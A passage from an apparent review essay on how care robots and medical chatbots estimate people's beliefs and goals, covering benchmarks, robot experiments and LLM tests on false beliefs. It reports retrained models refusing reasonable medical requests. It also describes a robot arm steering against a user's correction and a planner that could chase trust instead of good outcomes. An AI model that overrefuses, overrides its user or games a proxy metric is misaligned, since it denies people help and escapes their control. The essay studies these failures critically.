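The researchers compared that second map with the simulated person's actual beliefs. They paired objects of the same kind to minimise the total distance between the two maps, then divided that distance by the number of objects. The mean error was 0.356 metres per object. Perfect information about the objects and the person's movements didn't reduce it, so the robot's vision was not the main source of error. Some of the error came from the simulator, which doesn't give the exact position of a character's camera. Even when nothing in the house moved, the error was just under 0.25 metres.

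An average error of 36 centimetres could describe very different robots. One might misplace every object by about that much, which hardly matters for finding a pill box on a shelf. Another might place nine objects in ten exactly right and the tenth 3.6 metres off, which could put the pill box in another room. The pairing method also treats objects of the same kind as interchangeable, which is fine for spoons, but two bottles of different tablets would need separate labels.

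More importantly, the simulated person noticed everything in her field of view and interpreted it just as the robot did. The scenario lasted about a minute and did not include forgetting. A tired patient can look at a bottle without noticing it, and the robot's estimate would then be wrong however good its camera was. The 0.356 metres applies to the simulation, since the researchers ran the system on a real Stretch robot only as a demonstration.

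They then tested whether the robot could use the estimate to help the person. The robot listed the objects that the person was wrong about, according to the estimate, and a language model chose which ones to mention for a given activity, such as cooking a meal. When the model considered the whole list at once, it found 86 per cent of the relevant objects, but only 56 per cent of its choices were relevant. When it considered one object at a time, it found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects, but 77 per cent of its choices were relevant.

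The whole-list method has the higher F1, 0.68 against 0.53. The researchers still preferred the one-at-a-time method because they expected people to mind a wrong suggestion more than a missing one. That is probably right for kitchen utensils, but with medicines, leaving out 59 per cent of what a person needs to know would be much worse than mentioning a few things she doesn't.

### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

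Even a perfect estimate of a person's beliefs helps only if the robot notices when a mistake matters, chooses a useful action and carries it out. The benchmark *MindPower* covers more of these steps than a multiple-choice test does. According to *MindHelper*, it has 590 examples, each combining video and text. A system watches a video and writes down what it perceives, what the person believes, wants and intends, what the robot should decide, and which actions the robot should take. Some examples require the system to correct a false belief, and others require it to work out an unstated goal and help complete it.

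In MindPower, a system sees the whole video before it answers, and its proposed actions are never carried out. It can therefore describe a good way to help without having to choose the right moment. *MindHelper* also tests timing. Its simulated robot watches events as they happen, and its actions change what happens next. Under the rule of staying silent until the person is stuck, a robot that sees someone move David's apple to the refrigerator should wait until David looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetch it for him.

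The researchers tested nine existing models and a system of their own, MindClaw. The table shows MindClaw and three of the others, in percentages.

| System | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average of the two | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 99.5 | 55.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 94.3 | 53.2 | 0 |
| OneThinker | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
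| MindClaw | 35.7 | 99.9 | 67.8 | 14.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives 36.6 per cent for MindClaw's timely interventions, but 35.7 is the figure that fits the average.)

OneThinker never intervened, so its average of 50 is what a robot would get by doing nothing. GPT-5.4 scored only five points higher. It almost always stayed silent when people needed no help, but it also stayed silent in most of the cases where they needed it, so its silence does not show that it could tell the difference. A hospital that judged a robot by complaints about needless interruptions could easily miss this failure.

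MindClaw keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. A separate component, the Trigger, repeatedly decides whether to update the table, reason about the person's state of mind, act or do nothing. It follows rules extracted from successful and failed practice runs. The full system completed 14.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.1 per cent without the rules and none without the table.

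The second of those results is the clearest evidence in the paper that a place to store beliefs isn't enough. Without the rules, the Trigger did nothing in 61 per cent of the cases where it should have recorded a new belief, so the later stages had no new belief to use. Even the complete system stepped in on time far more often than it completed the task. Existing models may have failed because they misread the person or because they couldn't turn a correct reading into action. Their task scores don't distinguish these explanations, since the models had to provide actions and not the person's beliefs.

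MindClaw used about 4,500 tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per episode, half as many as GPT-5.4, so its advantage doesn't come from more computation. But it had rules learned from practice in the same kind of simulated home, while the other models had only a prompt. MindClaw also depends on its belief table at every step, so removing the table disrupts the system, much as removing the mental part disrupts MENTIS. The experiment therefore shows that MindClaw needs the table, but a differently designed robot might manage without one.

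The rule about when to intervene can also reward a robot for staying silent when a patient is about to take too much medicine. A man who wrongly thinks his dose is still due can take a second tablet, and his false belief doesn't stop him from doing what he intends. A benchmark for home care would therefore have to count false beliefs that let people succeed at something harmful.

### Checking forecasts against real people

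In all these tests, the system has to predict or support the behaviour of fictional or simulated people. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined how often researchers compare a system's forecasts with the responses of real people. They looked for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded to it, and the researchers scored a forecast of the response given that action.

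Jiang and Wang classified 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could categorise the main evaluation in 106 of them. Forty of these measured whether a system achieved its goal, 32 tested predictions of what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 tested whether a system could infer someone's current state. Only nine measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of these also scored a suitable forecast. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the sample's 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

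Recorded data can be misleading because people choose their actions to suit the situation. Suppose nurses remind patients to take their tablets either briskly or gently, and half of the patients are cooperative and half are wary. The gentle reminder works better for both groups. Cooperative patients take their tablets 90 per cent of the time after a gentle reminder and 80 per cent after a brisk one, and wary patients 40 and 30 per cent. But the nurses are brisk with nine in ten cooperative patients and gentle with nine in ten wary ones.

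With these invented numbers, the records show patients taking their tablets after 75 per cent of brisk reminders and only 45 per cent of gentle ones. A system that learned from the records without knowing which patients were wary would correctly predict what happens on the ward now, but it would choose the worse reminder for everyone. If the nurses chose reminders by tossing a coin, patients would take their tablets after 55 per cent of brisk reminders and 65 per cent of gentle ones, which shows the real advantage of gentle reminders.

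The two studies that met all the conditions assigned actions at random. In 2014, Mandel and colleagues randomly varied the next step in an educational game and scored forecasts of what the learner would do. In 2020, Soh and colleagues showed people a robot succeeding or failing at a task, then scored forecasts of how much they would trust it with other tasks. Some of the remaining seven studies nearly met the conditions. A 2022 study of trust in a robot, for instance, did so but based its predictions on the outcome of the robot's action, which nobody would know when deciding whether to take it.

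Jiang and Wang propose an experiment on negotiation that would also work for reminders. The system would prepare two messages, such as "It's time for your tablet" and "Would you like your tablet now or after breakfast?", and record its forecast of the probability that the patient will accept each one. It would then send one at random. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the patient accepts and 0.64 if the patient refuses, so lower scores are better.

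The forecaster would have to beat two simpler ones, one given the conversation so far but not the message the patient is about to receive, and one given only how often each message works on average. Beating both would show that the system can use information about a particular patient to predict her response to a particular message. MENTIS has not been tested this way, because its characters never respond to anything a machine does.

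Jiang and Wang's counts describe their sample, not the whole field. They widened their inclusion criteria after assembling the sample and found both qualifying studies only in a later, targeted search, so others may exist. Language models proposed the first classifications, and one researcher reviewed them. The other independently graded the most important cases and identified the same two studies.

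Passing this test would still not guarantee better help. In the educational game, a change that improved forecasts of what learners would do led to teaching steps that earned a lower reward.

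## Experiments in which people worked with robots

A robot can predict well what people will do and still help them badly, so researchers also need to test what happens when a robot acts on its estimate of a person's mental state and the person responds. Roboticists have run small experiments of this kind since at least 2009.

### Helping someone who looks in the wrong place

In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) turned the Sally-Anne task into a job that a helper could assist with. An experimenter locks cookies in one box and chips in another while a man watches. After he leaves, the experimenter swaps the contents. He returns with a written instruction to fetch one of the snacks and starts trying combinations on a lock. The helper has a packet of each snack to give him. If he is trying to open the box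 that used to hold the cookies, the helper should hand him cookies, even though that box now holds chips.

In one version, the helper was a humanlike robot called Leonardo. It kept its own record of the room and a separate record of what each person had seen. It used its record of what the man had seen to infer which snack he wanted, then pressed a button that opened a small box beside him containing the same snack. When the researchers took the buttons away, it pointed to where the snack really was. The researchers report that Leonardo responded correctly in every task, including one with two people, only one of whom had missed the swap.

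Twenty people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same tasks and made more mistakes. In the basic false-belief task, 14 handed over the right snack, three helped with gestures and three handed over the wrong snack. When the person at the lock had seen the swap and was trying the right box, four gave him the wrong snack. Several said they had trouble remembering where things were and who believed what. A nurse with eight patients could easily have the same trouble, so even a machine that only kept track of who had seen what might be useful on a ward.

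Leonardo had an advantage, though. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on people's heads and hands to the nearest millimetre, so the robot rarely had to work out what it was looking at. The people it helped also followed a script and never forgot anything they had seen.

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, applied the idea to Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that used its own cameras. They suggest that such a robot could stop a patient from taking the wrong medicine. In their staged scene, a woman puts a ball in a box, and someone else moves it to another box, either while she is out of the room or while she watches. She then goes to the original box. If she was out of the room, Pepper should point to the ball's new location. If she saw the move, Pepper should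 conclude that she doesn't want the ball and say so.

That conclusion is reasonable only if people remember what they see. Suppose a patient watches her daughter move the pills on Monday but goes to the old shelf on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, the robot would tell her that she isn't interested in her medicine, when she has only forgotten where it is. A robot that relies on its dose log can make a similar mistake when a patient forgets she has taken a tablet and reaches for a second, by concluding that she wants an extra dose.

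### Telling a partner that something has moved

Two years later the same researchers, as part of a larger team, tested a more developed version of the model on people who weren't following a script. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people to tidy a virtual room online with a cartoon robot. Each person saw a teddy bear on the left and a ball on the right. Fog then hid the room, and the toys swapped places. The robot asked which side it should start with. Each person worked with one of four versions of the robot.

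| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Went to the chosen side, said that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Said that the toys had swapped, then picked up the one in front of it |
| Desires only | Went to the chosen side, picked up whatever was there and said it was the object the person had suggested |
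| Neither | Went to the other side and said that it was picking up the object |

Afterwards people rated the robot on seven-point scales. They rated the two versions that took account of beliefs as more transparent (easier to understand and predict) than the two that didn't. Taking account of desires as well made no significant difference. The researchers had also expected people to trust the most transparent robot most, but the only significant difference in trust was between the version that took account of beliefs only and the version that took account of neither.

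The paper concludes that tracking mental states "mitigates false beliefs", but the questionnaire had no question about where people thought the toys were. The closest question was how much the robot had helped them understand changes in the room. Unsurprisingly, the two robots that had announced the change were rated higher than the two that hadn't.

The design also can't separate the effect of modeling someone's beliefs from the effect of speaking up. A robot with no such model could announce every object it finds out of place, and in this room it would have said much the same thing as the robots that tracked beliefs. The robot that tracked only desires was also an unusually weak comparison, because it gave false information, which is worse than ignoring what a person believes. When a person chose the left side to get the teddy bear, this robot picked up the ball and described it as the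 object she had suggested.

An experiment by Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange (2021), which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring help. People made sushi with a robot that warned them when they were mistaken about an ingredient and suggested what to do next. They recovered from their mistakes much earlier than people who got no information. However, a hidden person controlled the robot, so the result shows that well-timed warnings help, but not whether a machine can time them. Because the comparison was again with giving no information, the experiment also doesn't show what the belief model adds. That would have required a robot that gave everyone the same information whether they needed it or not. In a home with hundreds of objects, that robot would soon become unbearable, and belief tracking would probably be worth much more there than in a room with two toys.

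### Correcting the robot

In all these tasks the robot is right and the person is wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* also covers the opposite case, with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the arm won't do something, such as pick up the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's stored information and looks for one of four mismatches. The robot may have no record of that kind of object, may not have detected this particular one, may never have learned the action, or may have stored something that rules the action out, for instance that a drawer is already open.

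The robot explains the mismatch in plain language. If the user objects, for example by saying "But the drawer is closed!", the robot changes its record. This method needs no advance model of what the user thinks, because the robot learns the relevant part from her question.

The researchers gave the commands to the real robot arm themselves, and they say a user study should come later. Their figures come from 40 recorded scenes, each run three times on a digital copy of the robot. The robot correctly explained every failure to detect an object, but only 79 per cent of the cases in which it classed an action as blocked. Many of those errors occurred because its database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised the score to 92 per cent. The score would probably be lower in a new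 kitchen, because the researchers wrote the dictionary after looking at the failures and tested it on the same 11 scenes.

For medical use, the main problem is that the robot defers too easily to the user. When she says that a drawer is closed, the robot overwrites its own record, which is sensible because she can see the drawer. If a patient mistakenly says that she hasn't had her tablet, the same rule would overwrite an accurate log entry, and the robot would then help her take a second dose. The arm's intended users have motor impairments and are usually right about what is in front of them. A robot for people with memory problems would need a different rule, at least for anything they can't check by looking.

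### Getting between a person and an obstacle

*Guessing Human Intentions to Avoid Dangerous Situations in Caregiving Robots* (2024) deals with a physical hazard, a person crossing a room towards something on the floor that she may not have seen. Researchers at the University of Extremadura built a robot that runs a small simulation of the person in four steps:

1. It lists the things she might be heading for, such as a door or a couch.
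2. For each one, it plans the path she would take if she knew only about the objects in her field of view.
3. It moves a simulated copy of her along that path through the room as it really is, and checks whether she hits anything.
4. If she does, it looks for a place where it could stand so that she would see it and walk round.

The difference between the second and third steps represents her false belief. If the robot assumed that she could see everything, it would plan a path for her around the obstacle and never predict a collision.

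The robot knows roughly which way her body is facing but can't tell where she is looking, so it tries a range of angles for her gaze. If she would trip at any of these angles, it treats the situation as dangerous. It therefore allows for the possibility that she hasn't noticed the obstacle, without inferring whether she has. In the earlier example of the patient reaching for her pills, this was the simpler of the two remedies, and it recovered most of the loss.

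In 167 simulated runs, the robot judged the danger correctly 80 per cent of the time. Its errors, about 34 in all, were false alarms. Judging by the paper's other scores, about 54 of the runs involved real danger, so roughly four warnings in ten were unnecessary. The robot missed none of these dangers, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. The researchers also excluded 13 further runs because the robot had detected no intention in them, which means it couldn't have given a warning.

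Six volunteers then used a joystick to steer a figure through the simulated room, with a camera view that hid the ball on the floor. All six went round the ball once the robot came into view. In a real room, five people walked towards a chair while reading a sheet of paper. A backpack lay in their way, which they had been told to ignore. Each time, the robot drove up to the backpack and the person carried on safely, with varying degrees of surprise.

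Nobody made the crossing without the robot, so we don't know how many of these 11 people would have hit the obstacle. The surprise deserves more attention than it gets, because the robot has no loudspeaker and can help only by driving into view, which might make a frail person with a walking frame lose her balance. A robot that said "mind the bag" would avoid that risk, but it would annoy people who had already seen the bag.

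### Sharing control of an arm

People who can't use their own arms can operate a robot arm with a joystick, a head movement or a switch, but it is slow work. In shared control, the robot guesses what the person is reaching for and helps to steer. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, set out the usual method. The robot keeps a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities with every movement of the joystick. This is inverse planning again, with the joystick in place of the patient's glance. The robot then blends its own movement with hers:

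arm movement = α × robot's movement + (1 − α) × user's movement

The number α runs from 0, where she has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

In an example with invented numbers, a cup and a pill bottle stand on a table, and the robot starts with a probability of 50 per cent for each. The user pushes the joystick in a direction that she would choose with probability 0.6 if she wanted the cup and 0.2 if she wanted the bottle. After one push the robot's probability for the cup is 75 per cent, and after a second push in the same direction it is 90 per cent. The robot sets α to 0.7 and heads for the cup. But the user wants a straw behind the cup, and the straw is not on the robot's list of possible goals. The robot still gives the cup a high probability because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1.

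Now she tries to correct the robot by pushing right at 10 centimetres a second while it steers left at the same speed. The arm moves left at 4 centimetres a second, since 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. At these speeds, it won't move right until α drops below a half. An arm that moves against her instructions could be dangerous for someone with no use of her hands, especially if it is holding hot coffee near her face.

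Fu and colleagues try to prevent this in two ways. First, a language model updates the list of goals as the scene changes, using a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. For example, "put food in the oven" can appear once the oven is open. Second, if the person's movements don't fit any goal on the list, the robot hands control back to her. They tested the system with 12 people on various tabletop tasks, and report that it reduced the time people spent steering and left them more satisfied than the leading alternatives did.

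One related system, CASPER, settles on a single guess about what the user wants and, once it has confirmed the guess, carries out the whole task by itself. Fu and colleagues argue for keeping the person involved throughout, partly because their own robot still made small movement errors that users had to fix. Even when a robot guesses correctly what someone wants, it can fail if its gripper closes two centimetres off target. Time spent steering is an incomplete measure of success because it falls whenever the robot takes over, even if the robot is doing the wrong thing.

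### When the robot knows the target and people still aren't satisfied

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which the robot didn't have to infer what people wanted. Ten people with spinal cord injuries trained to use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The team randomly assigned them to manual or automatic control. The manual group steered the gripper in every direction themselves. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it.

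*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier account of the trial by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, reports that participants picked up six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most participants couldn't have grasped any of them on their own. The low shelf was harder for the manual group, because the gripper blocked the view and they had to work out how to approach objects lying on their side. Shelf height made no significant difference to the automatic group.

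The automatic group needed far less effort than the manual group but took about as long. Kim and colleagues report that the automatic group's satisfaction was not correspondingly higher. The questionnaire asked how the arm had affected people's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem, and someone who has learned to steer a difficult machine may well score higher on these than someone who has learned to click. As the manual group learned over the three weeks, their times and the number of commands they used fell markedly. A trial with only one session, like most in this field, would have made automation look better than it did here.

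This result complicates the idea that the robot misread what the person wanted, because she had clicked on the object she wanted the arm to get. If the arm still got something wrong, it was how she wanted to get the object. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) supports this reading. It reports on interviews with people with motor impairments and observations of them at home. They wanted time alone without a carer, were wary of what a fully autonomous robot might do when it failed, and wanted to be in control at all times. A robot that models only which object a person wants does not take these preferences into account.

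Ten people in two groups are too few to settle the matter, since one or two unusual participants could account for the whole difference in satisfaction. Designers can find out how much help someone wants without modelling her mind. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much the robotic arm helped, and all 17 arrived at a setting.

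The same interviews point to a problem with having a robot guess what the user is reaching for. Most participants could control only one or two directions of movement at a time, while a typical robot arm has seven joints. The researchers therefore built a system that uses the camera picture to work out which arm movements would be most useful, assigns them to the user's head movements, and shows her the result through smart glasses. They tried it with 24 people with a wide range of impairments. A user with so few directions available often can't steer the arm straight towards what she wants. She may have to move it left and then up, and a robot that expects direct movements could mistake the move left for a reach towards something else. Elmadagli and Renoux's complaint about robots that treat one group's behaviour as the norm applies here too.

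### Trust as a hidden variable

How much a person trusts a robot determines whether she lets it help and whether she notices when it is wrong. Too much trust can be more dangerous than too little. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in which people followed a robot that had already made mistakes. The participants may have assumed, correctly, that the experimenters had everything under control. Still, the experiment suggests that people may keep relying on a robot after they have seen it fail, and that a patient who follows a robot's advice has not necessarily judged the advice to be good.

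People also find it hard to judge what a robot knows. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed people videos of a robot pointing to where it thought a ball was, after someone had moved the ball behind a curtain. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms people looked at before it moved, to show where they expected it to point. When the curtain was transparent, their predictions were no better than chance. In a further experiment, the robot's eyesight was the opposite of a human's: it could see through a black curtain or couldn't see through a clear one. Only 26 per cent of people's first predictions were right, but this rose to 64 per cent after one demonstration and then stayed at about 70 per cent.

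Telling people what the robot could see helped less. With written information, 63 per cent of predictions were correct, compared with 44 per cent without it, but there were so few predictions that the difference could be due to chance. A hospital poster explaining that the delivery robot can't detect pain would probably not help much. Patients would learn more from seeing the robot pass someone who is calling for a nurse.

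A robot can't observe a person's trust directly, but it can estimate it in a POMDP, like any other hidden part of the state. Chen and colleagues (2018) built a planner that does this in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Unlike an object hidden behind a door, trust changes in response to the robot's own actions.

Suppose a robot has to clear a plastic cup and a glass jug from a patient's table, and the patient may stop it and do the job herself. The numbers in this example are invented. The robot starts with a probability of 0.4 that she trusts it. If she does, she will stop it from taking the jug with probability 0.1, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.8. If the robot reaches for the jug first, the probability that she will stop it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52.

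The robot could take the cup first. The probability that a patient will let it do so is 95 per cent if she trusts it and 60 per cent if she doesn't. If she lets it take the cup, the probability that she trusted it from the start rises from 40 to 51 per cent. If watching it succeed also leads three in ten distrustful patients to trust it, the probability that she trusts it now is 66 per cent, and the chance that she will stop it from taking the jug falls to 34 per cent. A planner that looks two steps ahead will therefore start with the cup, although clearing the cup has no value in itself.

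The planner should maximise good outcomes rather than trust. A robot rewarded only for raising trust could keep moving plastic cups forever and never try to move the jug. If the robot often drops jugs, it is better for the patient to stop it, so gaining her trust with an easy task first makes an accident more likely. The method therefore needs an accurate estimate of the robot's abilities at least as much as an estimate of the patient's trust.

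There is little evidence that theory of mind itself makes people trust robots more. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a study by Ruocco and colleagues in which people watched a robot take the Sally-Anne test and then played an investment game with it. On average, people invested more money in a robot that had shown more theory of mind, but their trust didn't change significantly from round to round. The Sally-Anne test doesn't measure how well a robot handles money, so the higher investment may be a sign of misplaced trust.

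### Prompting someone through a handwash

COACH is a device that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. It is unusual in this literature because its users really do lose track of what they have done. *Automated handwashing assistance for persons with dementia using video and a partially observable Markov decision process* (Hoey et al., 2010) describes a version that watches the sink with a camera. Its POMDP tracks the state of the task, such as whether the user's hands are wet or soapy, and two hidden facts about the user, awareness (whether she knows what to do next) and responsiveness (whether she tends to act on prompts). The device can wait, give a prompt or call a carer.

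A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why both are useful. A woman has soap on her hands and has stood still for ten seconds. The device starts with a 70 per cent probability that she knows what comes next. Someone who knows would have a 10 per cent chance of pausing that long, and someone who doesn't would have a 60 per cent chance. The pause therefore lowers the probability to 28 per cent, and the device tells her to rinse her hands. If she had paused for only two seconds, it would have kept quiet and let her carry on.

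She doesn't move. The device had estimated a 60 per cent probability that she was responsive. A responsive person ignores a prompt with probability 0.2 and an unresponsive person with probability 0.8, so the estimate falls to 27 per cent. If she ignores a second prompt, it falls to 9 per cent, and the device should call a carer. A timer with no model of the person would repeat the same prompt every ten seconds until somebody came in.

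The example doesn't distinguish refusing a prompt from being unable to follow it, which matters in dementia care. A woman who thinks her hands are already clean, or who dislikes being told what to do by a voice above the sink, will ignore prompts as reliably as one who can't follow them. A machine with only the example's two variables would call the carer in both cases, which is safe, but it would classify the first woman's refusal as unresponsiveness.

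Mihailidis and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, had already reported a small clinical trial of this version, with the camera and the POMDP. The trial alternated phases with and without the device, so it can show whether people manage better with COACH, but not how much of any benefit comes from modelling their awareness and responsiveness. To find that out, researchers would have to compare COACH with a device that gives the same prompts on a fixed schedule.

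### Who took part and what the researchers counted

Few of the people in these experiments resemble the patients in Fei and Zhao's argument. The volunteers who tidied the virtual room were 30 years old on average, almost two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate, and nearly three quarters had some experience with robots. *SARI* (2022), on a robot arm that learns from repeated use, reports two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot with one disabled adult. The non-disabled people used a handheld joystick and the disabled participant used a web page, so the robot also received evidence about what they wanted in different forms.

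Kim and colleagues did recruit the robot arm's intended users, but only those who scored at least 22 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking. This requirement was reasonable for their trial, though it means the participants were unlikely to have the lasting false beliefs that make a second tablet dangerous.

Some studies used good comparisons. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) deliberately gave people goals that the robot didn't know about, and compared three conditions: ordinary blending, a version that accounts for how confident the robot is, and no assistance. Including the last condition lets researchers find out whether help is worse than none. Because the pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory, they used a keyboard to move a simulated arm, whose mistakes had no physical consequences.

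Researchers usually measure ratings, completion times, numbers of commands and the share of correct responses. None of these experiments was designed to count injuries, which would take far more people than they recruited. If people tripped over a hidden obstacle on 2 per cent of crossings and a robot halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 crossings with the robot and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas the care robot's real-world test had five.

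Near-injuries are much easier to study because they happen more often. If people come within a hand's breadth of the obstacle on 40 per cent of crossings, and the robot halves that figure, about 80 crossings in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A similar study of medicines would use dummy tablets and count how often patients pick up a dose they have already taken, with and without a robot that tracks what they believe.

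## Tests of medical chatbots with scripted and real patients

Medical chatbots are much easier to test than robots, because a researcher can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in a day without furnishing a room or risking a physical accident. The tests are also needed, since about 16 per cent of American adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to the hospital doctor Sumant Ranji in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. In most tests, researchers write the patient's words, so they know what the patient believes and needs, but a real patient might tell the chatbot something else.

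### Users who say they believe something false

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether 24 language models could distinguish what a person believes from what is true. Dolan (2025) explains in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that they started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. In one task, the user states a belief and asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

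When a speaker's own belief was false, the newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) gave the right answer 62.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. But when the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models were right 95 per cent of the time, 1.6 per cent worse than when Mary's belief was true, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

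The newer models can evidently attribute a false belief to a person, as the Sally-Anne task requires. They fail when that person is the user, correcting the belief instead of acknowledging it. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the idea is a myth.

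Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, examined this explanation with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They replaced "believe" with other expressions and measured how much better the models did when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning that the models did better when X was false and the user was therefore right to doubt it. In each case the models were less willing to confirm a belief that they would have judged mistaken.

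Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction to the question. Without it, the models acknowledged an average of 48.3 per cent of false beliefs expressed with "believe" or three similar expressions. Telling them to check the facts lowered this to 37.2 per cent, and telling them not to check raised it to 80.7 per cent. Most of the failure therefore comes from answering whether X is true, which was not the question. The instruction not to check is only a partial remedy, since about one false belief in five still went unacknowledged.

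A patient who says "I vaguely remember taking my tablet" or "I'm certain I haven't had it" is using one of the two expressions with the largest gaps in the test. The comparison isn't exact, because the test used general knowledge, which can't tell a chatbot whether she took her tablet this morning. With access to the dispenser's log, the chatbot could correct her. It should also register what she believes, because if she is certain that her dose is due, she may take it whatever the chatbot tells her, and that risk is a reason to call someone.

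Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction not to check facts could also suppress corrections that users need. A medical assistant must be able both to recognize what a patient believes and to correct it when it is wrong. The obvious instruction to try would tell the model to restate the patient's belief before saying whether it is right, but Nguyen and Salim tested only requiring, permitting and forbidding fact-checking, each in a single exchange.

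### False beliefs the user takes for granted

People more often ask a question that depends on a mistaken belief than state the belief itself. A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain) might ask a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. She might also take a full dose of each and damage her liver.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested five models on requests of this kind, using 50 pairs of names for the same drug. The group's earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21.

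Both studies tested GPT-4o. It failed to acknowledge about 36 per cent of the false beliefs that users stated outright, but it accepted all 50 that users assumed without stating. In both situations, a pharmacist would recognise what the customer believes and then tell her that it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues next told the models that they were allowed to refuse. GPT-4o then refused 31 of the 50 requests, and when the researchers also reminded it to recall the facts about the drugs, it refused 47 and gave the right reason. The 31 refusals suggest that the model could often spot the mistake without help but had complied earlier because the prompt didn't say it could object. But permission to refuse also hints that something may be wrong, so the experiment can't fully separate failing to notice a false belief from noticing it and saying nothing.

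A reminder works only if the designer knows in advance which facts the patient will get wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained two of the models on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. GPT-4o-mini then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in its training examples, compared with 12 before. Chen and colleagues maintain that the training didn't make the models too ready to refuse, but out of 20 reasonable requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and the retrained Llama3-8B only 12. The models explained each refusal, but a patient with a reasonable question would still have to ask again.

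The user's phrasing also affects whether a model adopts a false claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open-weight models false statements in 19 styles and checked whether their answers changed. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were especially persuasive. Tentative statements and reports of someone else's opinion, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive. Larger models adopted the false claims less often than smaller ones. If the pattern carries over to medicine, a patient who confidently misquotes her doctor is more likely to mislead a chatbot than one who says she might be wrong, even though both need the same correction.

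### What someone wants from an answer

A chatbot can answer a question correctly and still misread what the person wants. For example, someone who is thinking about suicide may ask for ordinary information, and a chatbot that answers only the literal question fails to address the reason for asking. To recognize that reason, it would have to consider the question alongside whatever else the person has told it, or ask how the person is.

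Tests suggest that chatbots are unreliable even when the danger is more obvious. Ranji reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, didn't consistently offer crisis resources in a scripted case of a patient contemplating suicide. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), the service's suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. Lowering the threshold for an alert would not fix this, because the alerts do not follow the level of risk. It would add warnings for people who don't need them and might still miss some who do.

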